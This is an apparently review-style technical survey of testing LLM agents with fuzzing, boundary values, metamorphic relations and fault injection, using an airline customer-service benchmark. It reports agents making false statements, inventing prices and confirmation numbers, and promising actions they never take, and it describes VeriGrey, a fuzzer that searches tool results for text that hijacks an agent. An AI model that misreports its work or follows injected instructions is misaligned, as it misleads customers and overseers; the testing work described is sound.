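# Fuzzing, strategy-switching and boundary tests for LLM agent reasoning

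## How an LLM agent works and how software is tested with bad inputs

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a request, reasons in text, calls a tool such as a database lookup, and reads the result, repeating these steps until it finishes the task. Companies use these agents for customer service and programming, where a wrong step can cost somebody money. To find wrong steps early, engineers have borrowed the long-standing software testing practice of feeding programs random, extreme or broken inputs. They change one part of the loop (the customer's wording, say, or a tool's reply) and watch what the agent does next. Deciding whether the agent passed is much harder than making the change, and much of the research is about how to decide.

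### The agent loop

An airline's customer-service assistant is a useful example because many of the studies use one. *$\tau$-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with two settings, an online shop and an airline. The airline setting has 300 flights between 20 US cities, 500 customers, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks. A second language model plays the customer. The agent gets thirteen tools, six of which change the database, and a written policy it must follow. The current time in the airline setting is 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024.

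Suppose a customer writes that she wants to cancel her trip. A good run goes like this:

1. The harness (the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and limits) gives the model the policy, a description of each tool and the customer's message.
2. The model works out that it lacks the user ID, the reservation number and the reason for cancelling, and asks for them.
3. It writes a call to the tool `get_reservation_details`. The harness runs the call and adds the reply to the conversation: an economy ticket, no insurance, booked at 4 p.m. the day before.
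4. The policy lets anyone cancel within 24 hours of booking. The model compares the two times and gets 23 hours.
5. It lists what it is about to do and asks for an explicit yes, which the policy requires before any change to the database.
6. After the yes, it calls `cancel_reservation`, reads the reply and tells the customer about her refund.

A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's run. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) writes it as $(x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_T, o_T)$, where $x$ is the instruction, $a_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$ and $o_t$ is the resulting observation. The model also produces reasoning text at each step. It chooses each action based on the whole history so far, so a wrong booking time in step 3 remains in the history it uses for later steps.

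A tester can interfere at five places.

| Part of the loop | In the airline example | What a tester might do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer's message | Reword it, misspell it, leave out the date |
| Tool reply | The reservation record | Return a time-out, or a wrong booking time |
| Reasoning text | The comparison of the two times | Interrupt it with a correction or a new demand |
| Environment | The database, the clock, the tools | Change which tool works halfway through |
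| Required check | The 24-hour rule and the customer's yes | Miss the deadline by a minute, or withhold the yes |

The code of the airline's tools enforces some of its rules. For example, it returns an error message if a payment method is missing from the customer's profile. But it doesn't enforce the cancellation rules, so the required check depends on the model alone. If the model miscounts the hours in step 4, `cancel_reservation` still goes through, and the error can affect the customer's money.

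In *$\tau^2$-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark in the family, the customer can also act on the shared environment, as happens in technical support. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), another in the family, tests a developer's ability to build such agents. In ten of its 53 tasks, the developer receives a programming interface with planted faults.

### Four ways to test with bad inputs

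Fuzzing means automatically generating many unusual or malformed inputs and watching for failures. The name comes from a study of UNIX, a family of operating systems. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) recounts that line noise during remote logins had crashed programs, and the researchers decided to cause such crashes deliberately. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of Operating System Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) fed random characters to almost 90 standard programs on each of six versions of UNIX, and between 24% and 33% of the programs crashed.

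The rule, program or judge that decides whether a test run passed is called the oracle. Miller's oracle was simple because a program that crashes or hangs on random characters has a bug, whatever its purpose. Newer fuzzers choose inputs more carefully, many of them by tracking which parts of the code each input reaches, but they still look for crashes, hangs and failed assertions, according to the review *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) used updated versions of Miller's original tools to test software that AI agents had written, with inputs of up to 100 megabytes. Even this simple oracle was not fully automatic, since the researchers checked reported hangs by hand before counting them as failures.

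Programmers often get the middle of a range right and the edges wrong, for instance by typing "less than" where they meant "at most". Boundary-value analysis therefore tests values at the limit and just past it. A reservation in $\tau$-bench can hold at most five passengers, so the tester requests five and six at the top of the range and one and zero at the bottom. The tester would learn very little from a request for three. Under the 24-hour rule, a booking made at 3:01 p.m. on 14 May qualifies for cancellation and one made at 2:59 p.m. does not. The policy's wording is ambiguous for a booking made at exactly 3:00, so a tester has to decide the right answer before using that case.

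These limits are value boundaries. Agents also have workflow boundaries, points where they must check something, such as eligibility or consent, before they proceed.

Metamorphic testing is for cases where nobody has written down the right answer. The tester states a link between two inputs and their correct outputs, runs both inputs, and reports a fault if the link breaks. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define such a metamorphic relation as an if-then rule. For a pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$, the rule is

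$$R_{\text{in}}(x, x') \Rightarrow R_{\text{out}}\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

Here $f$ is the system under test. Whenever the inputs satisfy the relation $R_{\text{in}}$, the outputs must satisfy $R_{\text{out}}$. In the worked example, a version of GPT-4 had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It answered "neutral" to the original pair and "entailment" to a paraphrase of it. At least one answer must be wrong, and the tester can see that without knowing which.

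The relation can be something other than equality. On the $\tau$-bench airline, a regular member flying economy checks one bag free, a silver member flying economy checks two, and each extra bag costs $50. If only the membership tier changes, from regular to silver, the fee for two bags should drop from $50 to zero.

Fault injection disturbs a component of the system instead of its input. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) traces the idea to Netflix, whose engineers deliberately broke parts of their running service to see whether the rest would keep working, a practice known as chaos engineering. Gupta's version for agents puts a wrapper around every tool. On each call, with a probability the tester sets, the wrapper returns an error message or an altered reply instead of the true one. The faults include time-outs, rate limits, truncated replies, changed data formats and out-of-date records.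 A time-out is a reported fault because the agent receives an error, whereas an out-of-date record is a silent fault. For example, an agent might read an old record showing that a flight still has seats, see no error, and carry on with the booking.

### Why the oracle becomes the hard part

Unlike the programs Miller tested, an agent rarely crashes when something goes badly wrong. If the airline assistant receives a line of random characters, it will probably ask the customer to rephrase. If it calls a tool with a reservation number that does not exist, the tool returns an error message, the model receives the message as another observation, and the loop continues. In the shop half of $\tau$-bench, GPT-3.5 made about two calls per task with nonexistent IDs, and a crash oracle would have recorded none of them.

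The same input can also pass on one run and fail on the next. Gill and colleagues gave three models 50 attempts at each of their selected tasks, and identical starting conditions led to both success and failure. They had picked tasks with mixed outcomes on purpose, so their data cannot tell anyone how common such tasks are. A better guide is the measure that Yao and colleagues introduced, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of $k$ independent attempts. If an agent makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them succeed, the estimate is

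$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

For a task with six successes in eight attempts, this gives 0.75 for one attempt, 0.54 for two and 0.21 for four. GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. The gap is smaller for newer models, but it remains. In *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026), GPT-5 solved 79% of the shop tasks on average and 58% on all four attempts. Some of the variation comes from the simulated customer, whose wording changes from run to run.

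Fluent replies make an agent's failures harder to notice. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes promised an action after the customer had confirmed it, then never issued the tool call. Mistral-Large-3 invented prices, flight details and confirmation numbers. In both cases, the assistant would seem polite and competent to the customer.

Testers have tried four kinds of oracle on agents, and each has a hole in it.

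$\tau$-bench ignores most of the conversation and compares the **final state of the database** with the state a correct run would leave. For some tasks it also checks that the agent's messages contain certain strings, such as a price. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) favours this oracle because it requires no subjective judgement. The check also takes little compute. But in many airline tasks the right outcome is a refusal, which leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the shop tasks. GPT-4o scored lower on the airline tasks in 2024, at 35.2%.

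Checking only the final state also misses how the agent got there. Yao and colleagues concede that a pass may be "necessary but not sufficient", since an agent could return an item without asking the customer to confirm and still pass. Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 and found that between 27% and 78% of recorded successes, depending on model and setting, involved a violation such as a broken rule, a false statement or a neglected request. When they stopped counting those runs as successes, Mistral's airline score fell from 40% to 9% and GPT-5's from 60% to 44%. The oracle can also wrongly fail an agent that took a legitimate route the task's author had not thought of.

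The metamorphic oracle compares paired runs. Gupta adapts it to agents by comparing the outcomes of two runs, regardless of the route or wording each took. It needs no answer key, but it misses any error that both runs share. It also raises false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on three models that are now old, and only about 60% of the 937 reported violations they checked by hand were real faults.

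They did not find run-to-run variation to be a major concern, but their tests involved one answer to one text, with no tools or conversation. Variation is a serious problem for agents. If an agent succeeds on a task three times in four and its runs are independent, two runs on the same request will have different outcomes 37.5% of the time ($2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25$). Comparing one run of the original request with one run of a rewording therefore gives almost no information about the effect of the rewording. The tester has to run both versions repeatedly and compare success rates. Gupta's main experiment had two attempts per setting, which is few for such a comparison.

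An LLM judge is a second model that reads the whole trajectory against the policy and flags violations that don't show up in the database. Cao and colleagues got their figures this way, and when they checked samples by hand, they agreed with roughly nine in ten of the violations the judge flagged. Some of the false alarms came from treating "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different claims. The judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the three agents tested and scored best. This may look like bias, although GPT-5 also had the best database score, which didn't involve the judge. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports results from three judge models by different makers, so readers can see whether a verdict depends on the judge.

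Human reviewers can notice problems that no rule anticipated, including faults in the test itself. When Yao and colleagues read 40 failed GPT-4o runs, they traced four to a typo or an ambiguity in the benchmark's instructions for the customer. But reading trajectories is slow, and fifty attempts at each of a hundred tasks would produce 5,000 conversations. Reviewers also disagree with each other. For these reasons, $\tau$-bench's scoring does not use human reviewers.

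People could also replace the simulated customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared human participants with simulated users on the same 165 $\tau$-bench tasks and found that they behave differently. Whichever oracle is used, a pass with a simulated customer is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent would do with real customers than it seems.

### What "strategy" can mean for a model

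A reasoning strategy is the method used to solve a problem. Some tests check whether an agent changes its strategy when the old one stops working. Researchers can look for the strategy in the agent's reasoning text or its sequence of tool calls, but neither necessarily matches the computation inside the model that produced them.

Two airline assistants might each face a customer who booked 30 hours ago and has no insurance. One compares the booking time with the current time, while the other has only learned that customers with economy tickets are usually refused. Both look up the reservation, cite the 24-hour rule and refuse. Their trajectories could be identical word for word, so every oracle described above would pass them both. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their own method cannot detect flawed reasoning behind a correct output.

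Evidence on how much the reasoning text matters is mixed. Yao and colleagues found that agents writing their tool calls as plain text did better when they wrote out their reasoning first. A "think" tool did not help agents that used the models' built-in tool calling. Gill and colleagues left reasoning text out of their system for predicting whether a run would succeed, because it added nothing beyond the actions and observations. This result does not show whether the text reflects what the model computes.

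A tester can learn more by changing something that only one of the candidate methods depends on. For example, the two imaginary assistants respond differently to an economy customer who booked 23 hours ago. Yao and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale when they deleted the policy from the agent's instructions. GPT-4o's score on the shop tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, which suggests that it had been relying mostly on common sense. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, so it must have been using the policy there at least some of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 10.8% with the airline policy and 9.6% without it, so it made almost no use of the rules it was given.

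## Fuzzers that search for requests an agent mishandles

Testers had to come up with changes such as deleting the airline policy or moving a booking from 30 hours ago to 23 hours ago. A fuzzer can generate requests that no tester would have written. To test an agent, however, it must generate requests that a user might really send, and it must detect wrong results without an answer key.

### Testing a tool's documentation

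An agent's only information about a tool is a short description written by the tool's developer. If the description leaves something out, the model guesses. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović et al., 2025) presents a fuzzer that searches for requests where the model guesses wrong.

One of their cases is a tool that searches PubMed, a database of medical papers. A user asked for cancer papers from 2020 that use RNA technology. The agent searched for "cancer RNA technology 2020" and got a paper from September 2024, because the tool looks for those words in titles. PubMed has a special syntax for publication dates, but the tool's documentation didn't mention it. After the researchers documented the syntax, the agent wrote a correct date range and got a paper from November 2020.

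In that case the tool raised no error. ToolFuzz also looks for requests that make a tool fail outright, and there it works backwards from a bad argument:

1. A conventional fuzzer calls the tool directly with many different arguments until some of them raise errors. It is a taint fuzzer, meaning that it follows pieces of the input through the code, and it draws on a library of made-up but realistic data such as names and addresses.
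2. As a sanity check, ToolFuzz orders the agent to call the tool with exactly that bad argument.
3. A language model writes requests that a user might plausibly send and that would lead the agent to pass the bad argument.
4. The agent runs on each request. If the tool raises an error, the request counts as a failure.

The oracle in step 4 is almost as simple as Miller's. The researchers say it has no false positives, which is true in the sense that the errors really happened, but the documentation may not have caused them. Many came from web services, for instance, which can also return errors when they are overloaded.

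Wrong answers need a different method. A language model writes a template such as "What are some [venue] in [city]?" and then fills each gap with several phrases that mean the same thing, such as "SF", "San Francisco" and "San Francisco CA". The agent answers every version, and ToolFuzz applies three checks to the set:

- Did the agent pass identical arguments to the tool each time?
- Did the tool return identical outputs?
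- Does the agent's answer resemble the expected one? To get an expected answer, ToolFuzz puts the same questions to a language model and takes the majority answer. Another model call rates the similarity from 1 to 10, with 5 as the threshold.

ToolFuzz reports a failure only if all three checks fail. It includes the third check partly because the two consistency checks miss an agent that is consistently wrong. But the rule as stated misses that agent too. If an agent makes the same wrong call five times, it passes the first check, so ToolFuzz reports no failure, whatever the third check finds. The third check can still remove false alarms, such as those from a tool whose output changes between identical calls.

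In one example, the researchers gave the agent a route-distance tool they had written and asked for the driving distance from Paris to Lyon in five wordings. The agent produced three different pairs of arguments ("Paris", "Paris, France" and "City of Paris", with Lyon written the same way), and the tool returned two distances, 465 km and 939 km. The expected answer was about 465 km. The paper is inconsistent about which wording gave which distance, but it concludes that place names without a country are unreliable. When the documentation required the country, all five versions passed.

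### What ToolFuzz found

The researchers tested 35 tools they wrote themselves and 32 from the community collection of LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. They chose LangChain tools that needed no access key. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Since nobody had built a fuzzer for this purpose, the researchers used two simpler methods of their own as baselines. In both, GPT-4o generated requests likely to cause trouble. One method gave it only the tool's name and documentation, and the other also included the tool's code.

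| Method | Requests tried for tool errors | Distinct errors | Requests tried for wrong answers | Requests flagged | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with documentation | 28,824 | 38 | 7,308 | 124 | 11 |
| GPT-4o with documentation and code | 20,440 | 42 | 9,701 | 178 | 15 |
| ToolFuzz | 3,297 | 41 | 2,521 | 1,156 | 622 |

ToolFuzz found about as many tool errors as the baselines while using a sixth to a ninth as many requests, which matters when every request costs money.

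ToolFuzz found 622 requests that led to wrong answers. By the paper's own counts, that is 41 times as many as the better baseline found and 57 times as many as the other, although the abstract gives the figure as 20 times. These ratios overstate the number of separate problems because ToolFuzz flags requests in sets of synonyms, so a single gap in the documentation can account for many of the 622. The researchers don't report how many distinct gaps caused the wrong answers. A developer would also have to read 1,156 flagged requests to find the 622 real ones, a false discovery rate of 46%. Nobody checked the requests that ToolFuzz passed, so the number of wrong answers it missed is unknown.

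Repairing the documentation gave better evidence that it was at fault. Milev and colleagues gave GPT-4o the failing requests and had it rewrite the documentation, then ran an agent based on GPT-4o-mini on new tasks. With a command-line tool, the agent's pass rate on file-management tasks rose from 21.5% to 30.4%, compared with only 25.4% when the rewrite didn't use the failing requests. With a set of file tools whose documentation was already good, the pass rate rose from 22.2% to 33.4%, but a rewrite based only on the old text and the code raised it to 31.9%. So most of the gain with the file tools came from having a model rewrite the text, and the fuzzer's findings added about 1.5 percentage points.

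These results depend on the model as well as the documentation. A more capable model than GPT-4o might already know PubMed's date syntax, in which case the same gap in the documentation would cause no failure.

### The greybox loop

ToolFuzz does not use the agent's behaviour on one request to choose the next. Greybox fuzzers do use this kind of feedback. They observe a little of what happens inside the program as it runs, without analysing all of it. The loop works as follows, where $S$ is a pool of inputs (the seeds) and $D$ is the set of behaviours observed so far:

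1. Run every input in $S$ and record its behaviour in $D$.
2. Choose a seed $s$ from $S$ and decide how many variants of it to make. This number is the seed's energy.
3. Mutate $s$ to get a new input $s'$.
4. Run the program on $s'$ and record its behaviour $t$.
5. If the oracle reports a failure, save $s'$ as a finding.
6. If $t$ is not in $D$, add it to $D$ and add $s'$ to $S$.
7. Go back to step 3 until the energy is used up, then to step 2, and stop when the budget runs out.

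Step 6 makes the search cumulative. An input that gets the program to do something new may be one small change away from a failure, so the fuzzer keeps it and makes further changes to it.

In an ordinary program, "behaviour" usually means which branches of the code the input reached. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works badly for agents because the model's choices may not correspond to any branch in the harness. For example, a coding agent can read a file or overwrite it, and the harness may run the same lines of code in both cases.

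VeriGrey searches for text in tool results that could make an agent follow an attacker's instructions. It guides the search by the sequence of tool calls instead of the code branches that fuzzers usually track. A small wrapper around each tool records the tool's name and arguments before passing the call on, and a sequence that no earlier run produced counts as new behaviour. A seed gets one unit of energy if it led to a tool that no earlier run had called, another if it led to a new transition from one tool to another, and another if the whole sequence was new.

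In the airline example, suppose earlier runs had only produced `get_reservation_details` followed by `cancel_reservation`. A request that makes the agent look up the customer's profile between the two calls earns all three units: one each for a new tool, new transitions and a new sequence. A request that makes the agent cancel without looking anything up is more worrying, but it earns only one unit, for the new sequence, because the energy rule measures novelty rather than danger.

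Zhang and colleagues tested how much the feedback helps by removing it. With GPT-4.1 as the model, the full system achieved 70.7% of its test goals, and the version without feedback achieved 59.6%. On the hardest goals, which need the most steps, removing the feedback lowered the score by 21.7 points. This is good evidence that tool sequences can guide a search, at least towards goals that consist of making particular tool calls. They would help less in a search for arithmetic mistakes in a refund, because the sequence is the same whether the amount is right or wrong. Replacing the system's way of writing variants with a plainer method of mutation had a larger effect than removing the feedback, lowering the score to 44.0%.

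### Other substitutes for code coverage

Researchers have proposed several other measures of coverage. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) represents a multi-agent system as a graph and counts which agents, allowed tools, forbidden tools and handovers between agents the tests have exercised. Its benchmarks contain 403 such items. *Skill Coverage* (2026) starts from an agent's written instructions. A language model reads each trajectory and decides whether it tested a given instruction. The researchers first compare the model's labels with those of two human annotators. In the airline example, this measure would reveal that no test involved a customer with insurance, which a count of tool sequences might miss. None of these measures is designed to record whether a test reached the limit of a range, such as the 24th hour.

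Branch coverage is still useful for testing the harness itself. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined the branches in harness code that depend on the model's output. The best-covered component was the one that handles tool actions, and existing tests exercised every outcome for only 63 of its 165 branch conditions.

*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a greybox fuzzer for applications in which several agents work together. A language model reads the application's code and prompts, then lists everything each agent might do and every legitimate order in which the agents might take turns. Coverage is the share of each list that the tests have reached. FLARE reported 61 failures in 16 small open-source applications, and only five were crashes. In one of the other failures, an agent that was supposed to analyse property listings in Rome processed data for Milan. Three existing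 fuzzers used as baselines each found between two and six crashes and no other failures.

Coverage can't explain that difference, because the best baseline reached 90.1% of the listed agent behaviours and FLARE reached 91.4%. The baseline could not recognise a functional failure, whereas FLARE compared each log with a specification that a model had extracted from the code. The baseline may well have triggered the mix-up between Rome and Milan, or a similar failure, and recorded a pass.

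In FLARE, Hui and colleagues leave the user's request unchanged during mutation and vary the model, its temperature (the setting that controls how random its output is) or the order of the agents. This avoids the problem, which the other fuzzers have to solve, that changing the request may also change the right answer. However, some of the failures may occur in a configuration that the developer never intended to use.

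### Fuzzing an agent's memory

Some agents have a persistent memory, a store of facts from earlier conversations that they search when a new request arrives. In *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) study agents that misuse stored facts even though the facts are all correct. An agent might miss a relevant fact because the user phrased the question differently, or rely on an old address after the user has moved. Inspecting the stored facts one by one would not reveal either problem.

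Their fuzzer, U-Fuzz, solves the problem of changing answers by working out the new answer before it runs the test. A seed is a pair $(M, q)$, where $M$ is a snapshot of the memory after a series of ordinary conversations and $q$ is a question. Each seed has a reference $(a, E^+, E^-)$, where $a$ is the expected answer, $E^+$ is the set of stored records that support it, and $E^-$ is the set of records that are no longer valid. The part of the program that searches for new tests has no access to the reference.

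Each of the six mutation operators changes either the question or the memory, but not both, so the tester knows which one made the difference.

| What changes | Operator | Example | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Reword it | "Based on the information stored earlier, where does Emma live?" becomes "Where does Emma live?" | Same answer |
| Question | Ask about something else in memory | Emma becomes Bob | Bob's address |
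| Question | Ask about something absent | Who owns Project Orion? becomes a question about its budget code | No factual answer |
| Memory | Update a fact | Emma moves from Chicago to Seattle | Seattle |
| Memory | Delete a fact | Remove Emma's address | No factual answer |
| Memory | Change something unrelated | Add that Bob prefers skiing | Same answer |

A language model may help phrase a new question, but it does not choose what to change or make the final decision on whether the result is valid. For absent facts, the researchers use only private or invented details, since a model might know a public fact from its training and answer correctly without any memory.

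The feedback comes from the ranked list of records that the memory system retrieves for each question. U-Fuzz keeps a mutant if it retrieved a record that no earlier test in the round had reached, or if the ordered list as a whole is new. It then ranks the mutants it has kept by a score:

$$s = \frac{R_{\text{cov}} + n + m\,R_{\text{div}}}{2 + m}$$

$R_{\text{cov}}$ is the share of retrieved records that are new, and $n$ is 1 if the ordered list is new and 0 otherwise. $m$ is 1 for a reworded question and 0 for all other mutations. For a reworded question, $R_{\text{div}}$ measures how far the ranking moved from the original, with more weight on the top places. If a rewording retrieves five records, two of them new, in an order not seen before, and $R_{\text{div}}$ is 0.3, then $s = (0.4 + 1 + 0.3)/3 \approx 0.57$. The score does not depend on whether the test failed.

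Meng and colleagues illustrate an update with a case from an existing benchmark of long conversations. From stored fact to mistake, it would go like this:

1. The user says that he plays tennis with friends at the local park every week on Sunday, and the memory system stores this.
2. In a later conversation he says that they now play every other Sunday. The system stores the new fact and may keep the old one as history.
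3. He asks how often he plays tennis with his friends at the park. The expected answer is every other week. The new record belongs to $E^+$ and the old one to $E^-$.
4. Suppose the system ranks the old record first and the new one second. The oracle reports a failure, because a stale record outranks the valid one.
5. The model relies on the first record and answers "every week".
6. If the agent could also book courts, it might now reserve one for every Sunday, and half of the bookings would go to waste.

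This case illustrates what would count as a failure, but the paper doesn't claim that any of the tested systems made this mistake. Step 6 goes beyond the experiments, which stopped at the retrieved records and the answer. Step 4 also shows that the oracle is strict, because the test would count as a failure even if the model received both records with their dates and answered correctly. Some of the failures in the main results may therefore be ones that a user would never notice.

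The researchers tested four memory systems. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, each method had 8,000 runs per system. The table gives the average number of distinct failures over three repetitions.

| Method | Mem0 | A-Mem | Graphiti | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 12.7 | 21.7 | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| Feedback from newly reached records only | 27.7 | 31.3 | 30.3 | 30.0 |
| U-Fuzz, changing only questions | 33.0 | 57.0 | 39.7 | 41.3 |
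| U-Fuzz, changing only memory | 27.0 | 48.3 | 51.3 | 27.3 |
| U-Fuzz, changing either | 45.3 | 73.3 | 62.0 | 53.7 |

On a second benchmark, with 4,000 runs, U-Fuzz found 40 to 66 distinct failures per system and again did better than every baseline. These counts measure how many different failures the search found, not how often users would encounter them.

In the Graphiti column, U-Fuzz found 62 failures after reaching 46% of the stored records, while the fuzzer guided only by newly reached records found about 30 after reaching 47%, so greater coverage evidently doesn't explain the difference. Many failures involved records that a test had already retrieved, and they appeared only when a different question or a later update changed the order of those records.

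Developers who use a commercial memory service may not be able to see what it retrieves. To simulate this, the researchers hid the retrieval lists of Mem0 and Graphiti and had U-Fuzz keep a mutant when the final response was unlike earlier ones. With GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the models and 2,000 runs each, U-Fuzz still found more failures than random mutation or a language model choosing the tests. Without the retrieval lists, a tester can tell that the answer was wrong, but not whether the memory system found the wrong record or the model misread the right one.

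### Is a new sequence of tool calls new behaviour?

An agent can produce a new sequence of tool calls on an input it has already seen, whereas an ordinary program takes a new branch because of its input. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same call. The models were already old, from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Sonnet 4, and the study has a single author. Ten runs of the same task produced, on average, between 1.6 different sequences of tool names (GPT-4.1 and two others) and 3.3 (Llama 3.3 70B). *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found a similar range in 8,000 runs, from 2.3 sequences for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

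A fuzzer that runs each mutant once will therefore keep some by chance, and it will use some of its runs on variants of requests that did nothing special. This doesn't invalidate the failures it finds, since the oracle checks those separately. VeriGrey may be especially likely to keep mutants by chance, because its records include the arguments of each call, and Yagubyan found that arguments vary much more between runs than the choice of tools does.

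Exact comparison makes the problem worse. As *GraphACM* (2026) points out, it treats two sequences as different if one contains a single extra action. Yagubyan instead uses a similarity based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer sequence}}$$

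If one run makes three calls and another makes the same three plus one more, their similarity is 0.75. Runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.87. A fuzzer could measure how much a seed's runs differ from each other and keep a mutant only if it differs from the seed's runs by more than that.

In Yagubyan's data, however, variation in the tool sequences was related to success. Agents got 90% of runs right where the sequences were most alike and 61% where they were least alike, while differences in the arguments had no clear relation to success. So a request that produces many different sequences may be a good place to look for failures, even if none of the sequences is unusual. Inferring success from consistency is risky, though. On hard questions, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* found 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently, and its answer was wrong in 52 of them.

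A new sequence of tool calls doesn't necessarily mean new reasoning, either. An agent that checks the customer's profile before the reservation, instead of after, has a new sequence but probably the same plan. The assistant that counts the hours and the one that refuses out of habit have identical sequences. A greybox fuzzer would keep the request that reordered the look-ups and discard the one that showed whether the agent was calculating or acting out of habit, unless that request also led the agent to call a different tool. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists how to define adequate trajectory coverage among the open problems of agent testing.

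The other weakness of the analogy is that running an agent takes far more computation. A conventional fuzzer can run a small program thousands of times a second, so it can keep many useless seeds. Every run of an agent involves several calls to a language model. Zhang and colleagues stopped each search after 100 runs. If they had run every input ten times to separate the effect of a mutation from chance, they could have tried only ten inputs. Meng and colleagues could do thousands of runs per search partly because each of their tests is one question and one answer, with no long chain of tool calls.

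With budgets this small, finding no failures is weak evidence that the agent has none. If one request in a hundred triggers a certain failure every time, 100 independent random requests have a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, chance of missing it. If such a request triggers the failure in only half of its runs, the chance of missing it rises to about 61%.

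## Reworded, noisy and incomplete requests

A tester with a small budget can take a request that the agent already handles and change only its wording. This is a metamorphic test, so it needs no new answer key. The hard part is checking that the meaning hasn't changed.

### Rewording a problem

Semantic invariance is the name that de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, give to the property under test. A model $M$ has it for a rewording $\tau$ if, for every problem $p$,

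$$M(p) \equiv M(\tau(p))$$

where $\equiv$ means that the two solutions are equivalent. The researchers used eight metamorphic relations:

| Relation | What changes |
|---|---|
| Identity | Nothing: the model gets the same problem again |
| Paraphrase | The words and sentence structure |
| Fact reordering | The order of independent facts |
| Expansion | Extra explanation that the solution doesn't need |
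| Contraction | Inessential words disappear |
| Academic context | The problem becomes an exam question or textbook exercise |
| Business context | The problem becomes a task at work |
| Contrastive | A comparison with another scenario or a common misconception |

The paper's abstract describes all eight relations as meaning-preserving, but its method section treats the contrastive one as a control because the added comparison can mislead.

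Suppose a problem says that a car starts from rest and accelerates at 3 m/s² for 4 seconds, then asks how far it travels. The answer is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times 4^2 = 24$ metres. With fact reordering, the problem might give the acceleration and the time before mentioning that the car starts from rest. A contrastive version might add that another car moves at a steady 12 m/s. The answer is still 24 metres, but 12 m/s is also the first car's final speed, and a model that multiplies it by 4 seconds gets 48 metres.

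De Zarzà and colleagues gave 19 such problems, from fields including physics, economics and biology, to seven open models. The models had no tools, so the study tested written problem-solving, despite the paper's title. Each model answered each version once, in at most 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have cut some solutions short.

The researchers used a small language model to turn each solution into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and scored the solution by how close this list was to the one for a reference solution. They called a case stable if rewording the problem changed the score by less than 0.05. This is a weak substitute for marking the answers right or wrong, which they did not do. A solution that ends in "24 metres" and one that ends in "48 metres" could get almost the same score, because most of their words are the same.

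| Model | Average similarity to reference | Average change after rewording | Stable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.514 | 0.049 | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.529 | 0.072 | 69.7% |
| Hermes-4-405B | 0.618 | 0.109 | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.470 | 0.107 | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 | 0.143 | 64.5% |
| Hermes-4-70B | 0.667 | 0.086 | 50.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.445 | 0.211 | 27.0% |

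The paper's main claim is that larger models are less robust than smaller ones in the same family. Only the Qwen3 pair supports this on both measures of change. The larger gpt-oss model was much steadier than the smaller one. The larger Hermes model had more stable cases but a bigger average change, and the difference between the two Hermes models was not statistically significant.

The contrastive relation lowered every model's average score, by between 0.088 and 0.449. Academic and business framing made almost no difference for most models. Reordering the facts lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by an average of 0.171. With only 19 problems and one answer per version, some of these changes must be due to chance. The researchers included the identity relation to measure chance variation but did not subtract that variation from the other results. The percentages of stable cases correspond to whole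 numbers out of 152 (19 problems times eight relations), so they seem to include both the unchanged problems and the misleading ones. A model's true stability under harmless rewording could therefore be higher or lower than these percentages.

### Deriving the rewording from logic

A paraphrase can change the task by accident. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, give the example of a model that must decide whether "I own a car" follows from "My car has four wheels". It does, but if a tester replaces "car" with "vehicle" in the premise, it no longer follows, because the vehicle might be a quad bike. The model in the example correctly changed its answer from "yes" to "unknown", but a test that expected the same answer both times would have reported a fault.

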